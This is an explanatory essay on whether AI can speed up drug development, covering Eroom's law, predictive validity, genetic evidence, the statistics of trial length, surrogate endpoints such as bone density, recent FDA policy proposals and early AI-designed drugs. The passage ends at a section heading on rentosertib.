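*Hepatic Failure and Lactic Acidosis Due to Fialuridine (FIAU)* (McKenzie, Fried and colleagues, 1995) describes what happened to the 15 patients. Doctors examined them and tested their blood every week or two. In the thirteenth week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure and a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. The researchers stopped the trial immediately, but severe liver damage kept worsening in seven patients after they stopped taking the drug. Five of them died, and two survived after liver transplants. Three other patients had mild liver damage, and the remaining five apparently had none. The harm varied this widely even though the trial used only two doses.

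The likely cause was damage to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. Mitochondria have their own DNA, and cells probably built fialuridine into it by mistake. A drug could therefore work as intended against the virus and still destroy the liver, and weeks of treatment could pass before anyone noticed.

### Eroom's law

Disasters like these are rare, but ordinary failures are common and account for most of the cost of drug research. In 2012, Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States for each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

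Drug research became less efficient even as its tools improved enormously. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s, that DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and that the cost of testing collections of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. Yet the cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, and drugs were more likely to fail in trials than in the 1970s. This history is a reason to doubt that faster discovery tools, including AI, will automatically produce more medicines.

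Poor prediction was only part of the problem. Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes:

- New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones.
- Regulators and the public tolerate less risk than they did in 1950.
- Companies became used to solving problems by spending more.
- Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening improve a drug's chances in people.

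AI could help most directly with the fourth. It is less likely to change what risks the public will accept, and each better drug it produced would raise the standard for the next.

The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. Scannell told Lubroth that approvals per dollar have been roughly flat since then. But costs at large companies have kept rising. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025.

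### Why a better test beats more candidates

Scannell and Bosley think the main problem is predictive validity, which is how well a test outside patients predicts what happens in patients. They measure it with a correlation coefficient, where 0 means a drug's score in the test gives no information about how it will do in people, and 1 means the test ranks every candidate correctly.

In their model, drug research is a series of decisions made with imperfect information. Each candidate has a score in a laboratory test and a true value in patients, which nobody knows yet. Researchers take a candidate forward if its score is high enough, and it succeeds if its true value is high enough. A laboratory that screens more candidates can be choosier, but this helps only if the drugs that score well also tend to work well in patients.

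The next table shows the share of chosen candidates that would succeed in people, calculated with their formula. It assumes that one in a hundred of all candidates would succeed.

| Correlation between the test and results in people | Choosing the top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
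| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

Scannell and Bosley's central result is that, over much of the range they studied, increasing the correlation by 0.1 raises the success rate more than screening ten times as many candidates, and it can offset even a hundredfold change in the number screened. With a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates raises the success rate from 14% to 21%. Improving the correlation to 0.5 instead raises it to 23% with no extra screening. Better prediction matters even more when the test is very poor. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 does more good than screening a hundred times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise.

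An AI system that searches billions of molecules using a poor test will mostly find molecules that pass the test but don't work in people. Scannell told Lubroth that AI trained on poor biological models only produces wrong answers faster. But the table shows that with a correlation of 0.6, ten times as much screening raises the success rate from 35% to 52%. AI could therefore be very useful where a good test already exists, and more useful still if it helped researchers build better tests.

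Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, has a good animal test. Female rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and drugs that protect the rats usually protect women too. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* reports that phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 84% of the time, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Even so, only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, because companies have to follow more than 10,000 people for years to count enough fractures.

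Scannell and Bosley suspect that such successes help explain Eroom's law. A good test leads to good drugs, so researchers move on to diseases that lack one, and the average quality of the tests still in use falls. This is plausible but hard to check. To measure a test's predictive validity properly, researchers would have to give people many drug candidates, including many that had failed the test. Nobody can do that, so even experts have to guess how good their tests are.

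### Trials as a source of knowledge

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, argues that large Phase 3 trials are mainly for validating a drug, while small, early trials are mainly for learning how it behaves in the body and how the disease responds.

Teslo was replying to Dario Amodei, who had speculated in an interview that trials might take only a year once AI designed better drugs. She objects that a better chance of success does not make a trial shorter. She also thinks AI won't get close to certainty about whether a drug will work without far more data from people, because developers train most drug-discovery systems on results from cells and animals. If better models need that data, the speed of early trials limits how fast the models can improve.

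Teslo, in *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, illustrates the learning function with CAR-T therapy, a treatment for blood cancers. Doctors take a patient's T cells, which are part of the immune system, add a gene that lets them recognise the cancer, and return them to the blood. The treatment took several rounds to develop:

1. In the laboratory, the first versions killed cancer cells very well. When researchers tried them in patients in the mid-2000s, the benefits didn't last.
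2. The trials were small, often with fewer than ten patients, but the researchers took detailed measurements. The modified cells reached the blood and recognised the cancer, then quickly disappeared.
3. Immunologists already knew that T cells need a second signal to keep working, and the first versions provided only one. Researchers added the second.
4. In 2011, a team at the University of Pennsylvania reported giving a patient a very small dose of the new cells. The cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and survived for months.
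5. A larger trial in children and young adults with a relapsed leukaemia put 82% of those treated into complete remission. About 55 to 60% were alive after five years, compared with 10 to 20% before. US regulators approved the therapy in 2017.

The case supports Teslo, though not completely. The immunology literature already described the need for a second signal, so a more capable researcher, human or AI, might have included it from the start and saved years. But several other faults could also have explained the early failures, and measurements in patients narrowed them down. Even the people who designed the new cells called the strong response to such a low dose "unexpected".

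Some critics say that making trials easier would lead more patients to take drugs that have little chance of working. Teslo answers that the chance of success isn't fixed, because each trial can improve the next drug. That is a good answer when researchers measure enough to learn why a drug failed. CAST and ILLUMINATE were excellent tests of the drugs, but neither showed how the drugs had caused deaths.

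### Human genetics and better odds

Optimists can point to genetic evidence, which is clearly associated with higher success rates for drugs. People are born with different versions of genes, some of which make a protein more or less active throughout life. If people with a less active version of a protein rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent the disease, because these people already provide a rough test of what lowering the protein's activity does in humans.

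In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel, Painter and colleagues checked 29,476 pairings of a drug target and a disease against a large collection of genetic findings. They counted a pairing as supported if genetic studies had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait. Supported pairings were 2.6 times as likely as unsupported ones to get from Phase 1 to the market. The advantage was greatest in Phases 2 and 3, where trials test whether drugs work. The overall figure rose to 3.7 times when the evidence came from a catalogue of mostly rare inherited diseases, probably in part because researchers can identify the responsible gene more confidently.

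Tsepilov and colleagues later repeated the comparison with more genetic data and found a ratio of 2.76. Targets did best when the genetic variant changed the protein itself and the gene affected two to five broad areas of medicine, few enough to limit side effects. These targets were 4.8 times as likely to succeed. But the researchers found this combination by looking at the same drugs, so the figure may be lower for new ones. The machine-learning model they used to match variants to genes was also trained partly on targets in advanced trials, which may favour drugs that were already doing well.

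A larger problem with all these studies is that most of the genetic evidence appeared after the drug programmes had begun, so companies hadn't used it to choose their targets. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that it is therefore unclear how much genetic support would improve the odds if companies used it from the start. A drug that shifts a gene's activity in the wrong direction could also make patients worse, but Minikel and colleagues ignored whether the disease came from too much or too little activity because most of their data did not include this.

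Most genetic links haven't led to drugs so far. Larger studies linked another 645 genes to type 2 diabetes, and only two of them were targets of diabetes drugs already on the market. But companies have barely tried most of the others. Minikel and colleagues estimate that only about 1% of genetically supported pairings of a gene and a disease have reached human trials. AI could help sort through the rest and shorten the time between a genetic discovery and the first trial of a drug based on it, which averages 13 years.

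The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, by an investor in early-stage biotechnology companies, notes that biologics, which are drugs made by living cells, succeed about twice as often as conventional small molecules. It accepts that the rising cost of trials is the main cause of Eroom's law, but argues that AI could improve success rates as much as genetics or biologics did.

Improvements of that size would be very valuable, but trials would still be needed because most drugs would fail. Suppose the average drug has a 7.9% chance of approval and 5% of drugs have genetic support, close to the share Minikel and colleagues found among active programmes. If genetic support gives a 2.6-fold advantage, about 81% of supported drugs would still fail. Even with a 4.8-fold advantage, about two-thirds would fail.

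### Could better AI have foreseen the three failures?

An AI probably could not have predicted the result of CAST from the data available beforehand. Those data showed that extra heartbeats and sudden death went together, but not whether suppressing the beats would save lives. The company records contained no sign of danger, and the pilot study was encouraging. A very careful AI might have warned doctors that they were relying on an untested assumption, but the researchers already knew this and ran the trial to test it. Nothing in the published results suggests that anyone could have calculated in 1987 that the drugs would more than double the death rate.

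An AI might have done better with torcetrapib. The drug disturbed aldosterone and potassium, which ordinary blood tests can measure, so an AI that knew to look might have recommended a short trial that could have revealed the problem. The results would have been a reason to worry, but nobody could have predicted 58% more deaths from them. The drug also raised HDL and lowered LDL, so someone would still have had to find out whether the benefits outweighed the harm. The investigators couldn't agree on a cause even with the full results, so it is hard to believe that less data would have been enough.

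Fialuridine is the best example of how AI might help in trials. A case history published by the National Academies describes a man who had finished an earlier course of the drug. By December 1992, before the fatal trial began, he had nerve damage, signs of an inflamed pancreas and a build-up of lactic acid, all of which appeared again in that trial. He also had fluid in his abdomen. His doctors attributed the fluid to gallbladder surgery and could not explain the lactic acid. An AI system that compared every patient's results as they arrived might have flagged the drug as a possible cause and recommended a pause. BioWorld reported that, after the deaths, a member of a review panel recommended analysing trial data in real time and including a control group in long Phase 2 studies. Even fairly simple software could help with the real-time analysis.

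But this warning would have come from a patient who had taken the drug, not from its chemical structure, which would have been a less reliable guide. Zidovudine, didanosine and zalcitabine are similar molecules that can also damage mitochondria, but usually only mildly, and regulators approved them to treat HIV. An AI system that rejected every drug of this kind would have prevented the fialuridine deaths, but it would also have kept useful medicines from people with HIV. Fialuridine has a chemical group that may let cells build it into their DNA more easily, which could explain why it was so much more toxic. BioWorld reported that theory in 1995, after the trial had revealed the drug's toxicity.

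## How much of a clinical trial's length can be removed?

Drugs designed by AI will still need trials, but those trials might not have to take as long as today's. In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Dario Amodei that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast", a point he had also made in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to the published transcript, Patel then asked him to suppose that trials took a year, although Teslo attributes that figure to Amodei in her reply to the interview.

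Teslo is right that a better chance of success doesn't make a trial shorter, whoever suggested the figure. A company that is almost certain its drug works still has to sign up hospitals, recruit patients and wait for the drug to act. Later in the interview, Amodei argues that AI will find drugs whose benefits and safety are so clear that regulators could drop some of their requirements. He thinks the present system suits drugs that "barely work and often have serious side effects".

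They are partly talking about different ways a drug can be better. It may be more likely to work, or it may have a larger effect, and a larger effect can greatly shorten a trial.

### Where the time goes

| Part of the trial | What takes the time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Safety data, ethics review, contracts with hospitals | Clearer rules, standard contracts, AI that drafts documents |
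| Recruitment | Finding eligible patients who agree to take part | More hospitals, broader entry rules, AI that searches medical records |
| Treatment and follow-up | Waiting for the drug to act and for outcomes to occur | Stronger drugs, more patients, outcomes that appear earlier |
| Analysis and review | Checking data, writing the application, the regulator's assessment | AI, more reviewers |

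Much of the set-up time has nothing to do with biology. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a US Department of Health and Human Services plan to speed up early trials, reports that companies take an average of 380 days from requesting a first meeting with the FDA to applying to test a drug in people. The plan also reports that, on top of the FDA's 30-day review, ethics approval and contract negotiations can delay the first patient by up to 13 months. In Australia, trials can begin within 70 days of the final trial plan, so an American company that lost the full 13 months could save about a year by matching Australia. The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) reports that Phase 1 trials that can take up to two years in the United States finish in nine months in China.

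Companies also do work that nobody requires. FDA (2026) estimates that they could save 6 to 12 months by preparing only the manufacturing data that a first trial needs. HHS cites a study that judged 45% of changes to trial plans at least partly avoidable. AI could help with both problems by drafting applications and finding faults in a plan before the trial starts, but it can't make a hospital's lawyers sign a contract. The law firm Cooley argues in *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) that the gap lies in the regulatory process itself, so AI can't close it within the FDA's existing framework.

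A trial can be set up very quickly when everyone involved wants it to be. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after researchers drafted the plan. Three months later, it showed that dexamethasone, a steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

Recruitment is harder to speed up. Doctors have little time to discuss trials with patients, strict entry rules exclude many who are willing, and some patients can't afford the travel. AI can search records for people who qualify and suggest which hospitals are likely to have them. OpenAI cites an estimate from the consultancy McKinsey that AI tools for trials could cut the clinical phases by more than 20%. A 20% cut to the 8.3-year median, excluding the FDA's review, would save about a year and a half. But this is a forecast, and the average time in trials rose from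 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018. Those years came before today's AI tools, but electronic records and cheap computing were already available.

Analysis and review may be the easiest parts for AI to speed up, but they are also short. The FDA began using AI in its reviews in May 2025, but even an instant review would save only about ten months. For most slow diseases, treatment and follow-up are the largest remaining part.

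### How a stronger drug shortens a trial

Many large trials continue until enough patients have had the outcome under study, such as a fracture or a heart attack. Statisticians call each occurrence an event. If only five people in a trial of 10,000 break a bone, researchers learn almost nothing about whether the drug prevents fractures, because chance alone could produce any split of the five between the drug and control groups.

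The standard formula for the number of events, when half the patients get the drug, is:

*events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln r)² ≈ 42 ÷ (ln r)²*

Here *r* is the event rate with the drug divided by the rate without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 1.28 gives the trial 90% power, a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. If the drug cuts the event rate by 30%, *r* is 0.7 and the trial needs about 330 events. If the drug halves the rate, the trial needs about 90.

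Suppose that 10,000 people take part and that 2% of the untreated half, or 100 people, have an event each year. If the drug cuts the rate by 30%, the treated half has 70 events a year, so the trial records 170 a year in total and reaches 330 in 1.9 years. The table gives the same calculation for weaker and stronger drugs.

| Cut in the event rate | Events needed | Time with 10,000 people | Time with 20,000 people |
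|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 840 | 4.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% | about 330 | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| 50% | about 90 | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| 70% | about 30 | 2.7 months | 1.3 months |

These times leave out recruitment and assume that the drug works fully from the first day, so real trials take longer. Still, Amodei has a good point, because a trial of a drug that halves the event rate takes less than a third as long as a trial of one that cuts it by 30%. Teslo acknowledges in a footnote that researchers sometimes stop a trial early because the benefit is overwhelming. She says this isn't a general solution, which is fair as long as most drugs have modest effects. If AI produced many drugs with large effects, early stopping would become much more common.

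Spending more to enroll more patients can also shorten a trial, since twice as many patients produce events twice as fast. But recruiting the extra 10,000 people takes time, which can offset much of the time saved.

Good drugs make later trials slower, because doctors can't ethically withhold an effective treatment from the comparison group. Suppose a standard drug has already halved the event rate, from 2% a year to 1%, and a new drug cuts it by a further 30%. The trial still needs 330 events, but 10,000 people now have only 85 a year, so it takes 3.9 years instead of 1.9. Successful drugs from AI would slow later trials in the same way for every disease they didn't cure.

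One reader who objected to Teslo's article at Asimov Press argues that if a drug made every patient with a chronic disease healthy by every measure within a few months, nobody would need 15 years of studies to show that it worked and was safe. The formula supports this for the drug's benefits, but safety is different because a drug can cure a disease in months and cause cancer ten years later.

### Harms that a short trial would miss

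Suppose that 3,000 people take a new drug and none of them suffers liver failure. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the highest risk that remains plausible after no cases is roughly three divided by the number of people treated. The researchers still can't rule out a risk of 1 in 5,000, which would mean 2,000 cases among ten million users.

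A company could respond to a stronger drug by running a smaller trial instead of a shorter one. If the drug halves the event rate, a trial of 3,000 people collects 90 events in about two years. Only 1,500 of them take the drug, so the trial could miss a side effect that kills 1 in 600 patients.

Harms that also occur without the drug are even harder to detect. Suppose 1% of patients have a stroke each year anyway, and the drug raises that rate by 20%. By the same formula, researchers would need about 1,260 strokes to detect the increase reliably, and a trial of 10,000 people would take more than eleven years to record that many. If the drug were strong enough for its benefit to be proven in seven months, the trial would end after about 64 strokes.

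Other harms take a long time to develop, and adding patients to a trial doesn't make them appear sooner. If a drug causes damage after five years, a one-year trial of 100,000 people will end before the damage appears. Researchers might spot an early warning in the blood, if they know what to look for. Otherwise people have to take the drug for five years, either in a trial or after approval.

How long a trial should last is partly a question of who should bear the risk. Someone with a fatal cancer may reasonably accept the risk of an unknown harm in five years, while a healthy person taking a pill to prevent a distant illness has much less reason to. In *AI in Medicine* (2026), the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, expects companies to cite faster discovery to argue for shorter or smaller trials, and in some cases for no traditional trial of whether the drug works. It warns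 that this could shift unresolved risk onto patients.

### Osteoporosis and the search for a faster endpoint

Osteoporosis is a useful test of the dispute because most of its drugs already succeed in Phase 3, thanks to a good animal test. Yet those trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 people, last three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Fractures are infrequent even among people with weak bones, and they depend on age and falls as well as bone strength.

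Long trials also discourage investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research. About 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on a surrogate endpoint, an early marker that stands in for an outcome patients feel, compared with about half of approvals for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending, and the study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises such spending by 7% to 23%. If AI speeds up discovery everywhere but trials stay as long as they are now, companies may develop most of the new drugs for diseases whose endpoints can be measured quickly.

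Bone mineral density is the obvious surrogate for fractures. Doctors have measured it routinely since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial records it. It still took 12 years to persuade the FDA to accept it formally, according to *Proxy Praxis*, a series from the American think tank IFP.

A group of academics started the project, called SABRE, in 2013. They needed only the results of trials that companies had already run. Obtaining them took years, because many had changed owners through mergers and licensing deals, and each transfer required legal negotiations. According to the University of California, San Francisco, the group eventually collected data from 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients, run by about 15 companies. It had analysed the data by 2018. For both spine fractures and other fractures, changes in at least one measure of bone density accounted for more than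 65% of the differences between trials in how well the drugs prevented fractures (R² above 0.65).

The regulatory process took another seven years. SABRE submitted its first letter to the FDA in 2018, and the agency accepted its full plan in 2022. In 2024 the FDA promised a decision by January 2025, but it did not approve the measure until 19 December 2025. SABRE had about $2 million for the whole effort, some of it from the National Dairy Council, and its leaders did the work alongside their university jobs. Any company can use a surrogate once the FDA has accepted it, so no single company has much reason to pay for the evidence.

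AI could have saved some of this time by tracing datasets, converting them into one format and running the analysis. One of SABRE's leaders thought hiring more staff to handle the data would have helped. But neither AI nor extra staff could have forced a company to share its results or the FDA to decide sooner. A newly discovered marker would take even longer, because researchers would first have to run trials to show whether it predicts anything.

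IFP expects trials based on bone density to need 500 to 1,000 patients, take less than 18 months and cost under $100 million. The time estimate looks too low for trials that use the measure the FDA accepted, which is the change in hip density after 24 months (FDA, 2025), because each patient needs two years of follow-up. The FDA says fracture trials take two to five years, so using bone density instead would save between almost nothing and about three years, plus whatever time companies save by recruiting fewer people. The reductions in patient numbers and cost are much larger, and may bring back companies that had given up on the disease.

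#### What a surrogate can hide

In an earlier trial, fluoride made bones denser but didn't reduce fractures, because it changed the chemistry of the bone and made it more brittle. IFP considers fluoride an exception, since nearly all other osteoporosis drugs work by slowing the breakdown of bone or stimulating new growth, and animal tests of bone strength should now catch a similar drug. That is more reassuring for drugs like the ones SABRE studied than for an AI-designed drug that works in a new way, which SABRE's statistics don't cover.

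A trial can also miss a harm even when its surrogate correctly predicts the benefit. Merck's drug odanacatib prevented fractures, but the company abandoned it after further analysis showed a higher risk of stroke. The programme had included more than 16,000 women over 12 years. Suppose that 1% of patients normally have a stroke during a two-year trial and that a drug raises this risk by a third. A bone-density trial with 500 patients in each group would record about five strokes without the drug and seven with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

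CAST and torcetrapib are worse examples, because the drugs improved the marker but more patients died. Regulators still rely widely on surrogates, usually after negotiating case by case with each company. Since 1992, the FDA has also been able to grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, if the company then runs a trial to confirm that benefit. This can give patients a useful drug years earlier, but it can also leave an ineffective one on the market for years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011 and withdrew its approval in 2023 after a larger trial found no benefit.

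### Why the COVID-19 vaccine trials were fast

Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their COVID-19 vaccine, with about 44,000 participants, on 27 July 2020. US regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use four and a half months later, on 11 December. That this was enough time for a new kind of vaccine raises the question of why other trials need years.

The main reason is that events accumulated quickly. The virus was spreading fast, and about 7% of people who received the placebo developed COVID-19 per year, more than three times the rate in the example above. The vaccine was also 95% effective. Of the 170 cases in the final analysis, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 were in the vaccine group. The companies had planned for 164 cases so that they could show the vaccine was at least 30% effective even if its true effectiveness was only 60%. Protection also began within weeks,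 so the trial didn't need to run for years to detect it.

Money and organisation removed most of the other delays. Governments ordered doses in advance, which let companies start manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Companies overlapped phases they would normally run one after another, volunteers were plentiful, and regulators examined data as they arrived. Scientists had also spent years studying related coronaviruses and the mRNA technology behind the vaccine, and the four and a half months don't include that work.

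Even so, the companies had to wait for safety data. On 9 November, after 94 cases, they announced that the vaccine was more than 90% effective. The FDA wanted a median of two months of safety follow-up after the second dose, and the trial reached that only later in the month. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine, enough to rule out harms more common than about 1 in 7,000. A rarer harm, inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men, was discovered after vaccination campaigns had begun.

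Other trials could copy the advance funding, overlapping phases and continuous review, but not a pandemic's event rate. A vaccine trial for a disease that strikes one person in a thousand each year would need many more people or much more time. Amodei mentions COVID-19 as an example of the limits, because getting the vaccine to everyone took about a year and a half.

### Which rules are changing?

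American regulators proposed many changes in 2025 and 2026, but few are binding. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026) describes most of the June 2026 package as proposals, non-binding drafts, requests for information and voluntary pilots. The FDA's leadership has also been unstable. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). Sara Brenner is the next acting commissioner.

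#### One large trial instead of two

In 1962 Congress required companies to provide substantial evidence that their drugs work, and the FDA took this to mean two good trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to accept one trial plus other supporting evidence. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), who have both since left their posts, announced that one trial would become the norm.

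The draft guidance that followed in June is more cautious. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) notes that the draft lists the one-trial route first but doesn't explicitly make it the default. A single trial should normally be "highly persuasive", with a broad group of patients, an outcome that matters to them and a large, statistically strong benefit. Otherwise the company needs strong support from related trials. Ropes & Gray thinks the draft may largely describe what the FDA already does, since the agency has approved many new drugs based on one main trial.

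By the usual standard, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two independent trials. If AI helped companies bring 1,000 useless drugs to Phase 3, about 25 would pass one such trial, but probably at most one would pass two.

A single trial can guard against luck as well as two can if regulators demand a stronger result, but it then needs more events than an ordinary trial. For a drug that cuts events by 30%, one trial with 90% power needs about 640 events to match the 1 in 1,600 standard. Two ordinary trials need 660 in total, with only an 81% chance that both succeed. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so combining them may save little time. Larger savings come from accepting weaker evidence, or from a drug so effective that its result is overwhelming anyway.

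A second trial also protects against mistakes that a larger sample can't fix, such as an unusual group of patients or errors by the organisation that ran the first trial. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports a concern that one trial may not reveal all the benefits and risks for conditions such as diabetes, where patients are numerous and varied. Prasad and Makary said that the FDA might still ask for two trials if it was unclear how a drug works or if the outcome is a surrogate. A company that shortens an osteoporosis trial by measuring bone density might therefore lose some of the time saved to a second trial. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials also worried about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

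#### Borrowing evidence from earlier trials

Bayesian methods let researchers start with an estimate based on earlier evidence and update it as new results arrive. The FDA issued draft guidance on using them in drug trials in early 2026, and the Pfizer–BioNTech trial had already used a Bayesian method. If earlier trials provide as much information as 100 events, a new trial that would have needed 330 events needs only about 230. With 10,000 people, it would take 1.4 years instead of 1.9.

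However, the earlier evidence may be too favourable. Companies choose drugs for Phase 3 because they did well in Phase 2, and some of those drugs did well by luck. A trial that counts the Phase 2 results again will therefore tend to overestimate how well the drug works. The risk will be greater if companies use an AI system's predictions as the starting estimate, because a confident but wrong prediction would make a weak drug look better than it is.

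Several drugs can also share one comparison group. Four separate trials with 1,000 patients in each group need 8,000 people, while one trial of all four drugs needs 5,000. RECOVERY tested several treatments in this way. In June 2026 the FDA published revised draft guidance on such designs. However, a problem with the shared group affects the results for every drug.

#### Starting trials sooner

Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. The regulator can still inspect or stop a trial, but it doesn't repeat the committee's scientific review. Teslo wants a similar system for most Phase 1 trials of conventional drugs in the United States, with exceptions for riskier treatments such as new gene therapies. She reports that Australian sites can start giving patients drugs about twice as fast, though the figure comes from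 informal interviews. Because the FDA's review is short, most of the gain would have to come from less preparation and quicker contracts. The risk is that the committee misses a danger that a second reviewer would have caught, so its expertise is very important.

*FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) describes a milder US approach, a pilot launched on 15 September 2026 that pairs drug companies with research institutions. The institutions help companies prepare their applications, and the FDA can review finished parts before it receives the rest. The 30-day clock still starts only when the application is complete. Ropes & Gray points out that working with an institution also takes time, which could cancel some of the benefit. Diamantas reported strong interest in the pilot, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage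 trial pilot*, but that doesn't show how much time the pilot will save.

The FDA also wants companies to do fewer animal tests. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase them out for antibodies and some other drugs. HHS lists three further drafts between December 2025 and May 2026. Another draft covers the use of computer models of the body to choose a first dose. These changes could save months before the first trial but would not shorten the trials themselves.

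The first volunteers are the people at risk. In 2006, six healthy men in London became critically ill within hours of taking TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at much higher doses. The case is a reason both to distrust animal tests and to be careful about replacing them with models that have a shorter record.

#### Computer-generated control patients

Companies can train an AI model on past trials to predict how each new patient would have fared without the drug. The safer way to use these predictions is to keep a real comparison group and adjust the results for some of the differences between patients that the model predicts. When the outcome is a score, such as a memory test, a correlation of 0.5 between predictions and results lets researchers use about 25% fewer patients, and a correlation of 0.7 about 50% fewer. European regulators endorsed one such method in 2022.

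Replacing the comparison group would save more, particularly in rare diseases, where a company may struggle to find enough patients for even one group. The FDA's June draft allows comparisons with patients outside the trial in some circumstances, such as severe or rare diseases with no good treatment. OpenAI gives the example of a planned trial for FOXG1 syndrome, a rare brain disorder, for which the company Citizen Health will use symptom histories from families' medical records as the comparison.

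This works best when the disease takes a predictable course and the drug has a dramatic effect. It is dangerous when patients' outcomes vary a lot, because a model of past patients can't account for this year's patients being healthier or receiving better care. In CAST, the real placebo group exposed the drugs' harm. A simulated group that overestimated the normal death rate could have hidden it.

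#### OpenAI's proposals

In its policy proposals of April 2026, OpenAI asks governments to make health data easier for researchers to use, give universities and public laboratories access to advanced AI, pay for more laboratories and trial capacity, and train scientists to use AI. It does not propose changing the standards for approval. More trial capacity would let more drugs be tested at once, which addresses Amodei's worry that new discoveries will overload the system. It would shorten an individual trial only where a shortage of sites or staff is causing the delay.

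Better access to data could shorten trials more, because SABRE spent about five years gathering and analysing results that already existed. The main risk is to privacy, since detailed medical records can identify people even without their names. OpenAI recommends removing identifying details and strictly limiting the use of sensitive health data to train AI models. But those limits would restrict the human data that Teslo thinks AI needs to design better drugs.

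## What have AI-designed drugs shown in trials so far?

As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is the closest to approval. Rentosertib, a pill for a fatal lung disease, entered Phase 3 in September 2026. Several earlier candidates have failed. These drugs are the most direct evidence on whether AI can produce medicines that work in people, but there are few of them, and AI played a different role in each.

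### What counts as an AI-designed drug?

AI can choose a drug's target, design the molecule, rank compounds that chemists have proposed, or find a new use for an old drug. Companies have called drugs from all of these uses "AI-discovered", and there is no agreed minimum for how much AI must contribute. AI's role affects what a successful trial shows. If AI designed a molecule for a target that other drugs had already shown to be effective, success is evidence that AI is good at chemistry, but not that it understands the disease.

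Rentosertib has one of the strongest claims to being AI-designed, because the company Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the target and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI system ranked possible targets using data from scarred lung tissue, along with papers, patents and grant applications. The researchers told it to consider only kinases, a family of enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and to favour new targets that a small molecule could reach. It ranked a kinase called TNIK first. Biologists had already linked TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for treating this lung-scarring disease.

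A second AI system then generated molecules to fit TNIK, using published crystal structures of the enzyme, two of which showed earlier inhibitors bound to it. The researchers chose which pocket of the enzyme to target and which chemical bonds the molecule should form. The team had to improve the first good candidates because liver enzymes broke them down too quickly. The chemists made 79 molecules in all and chose the 55th. AI contributed a great deal, but it relied on existing biological research and many human decisions.

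Companies' timelines need similar care. In 2019 Insilico announced that its AI had designed a molecule for another kinase, DDR1, in 21 days. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of the field, notes critics' objections that the work relied on much earlier knowledge of what binds to DDR1 and that the timeline left out developing the model.

### Rentosertib: a fast start and ordinary trials

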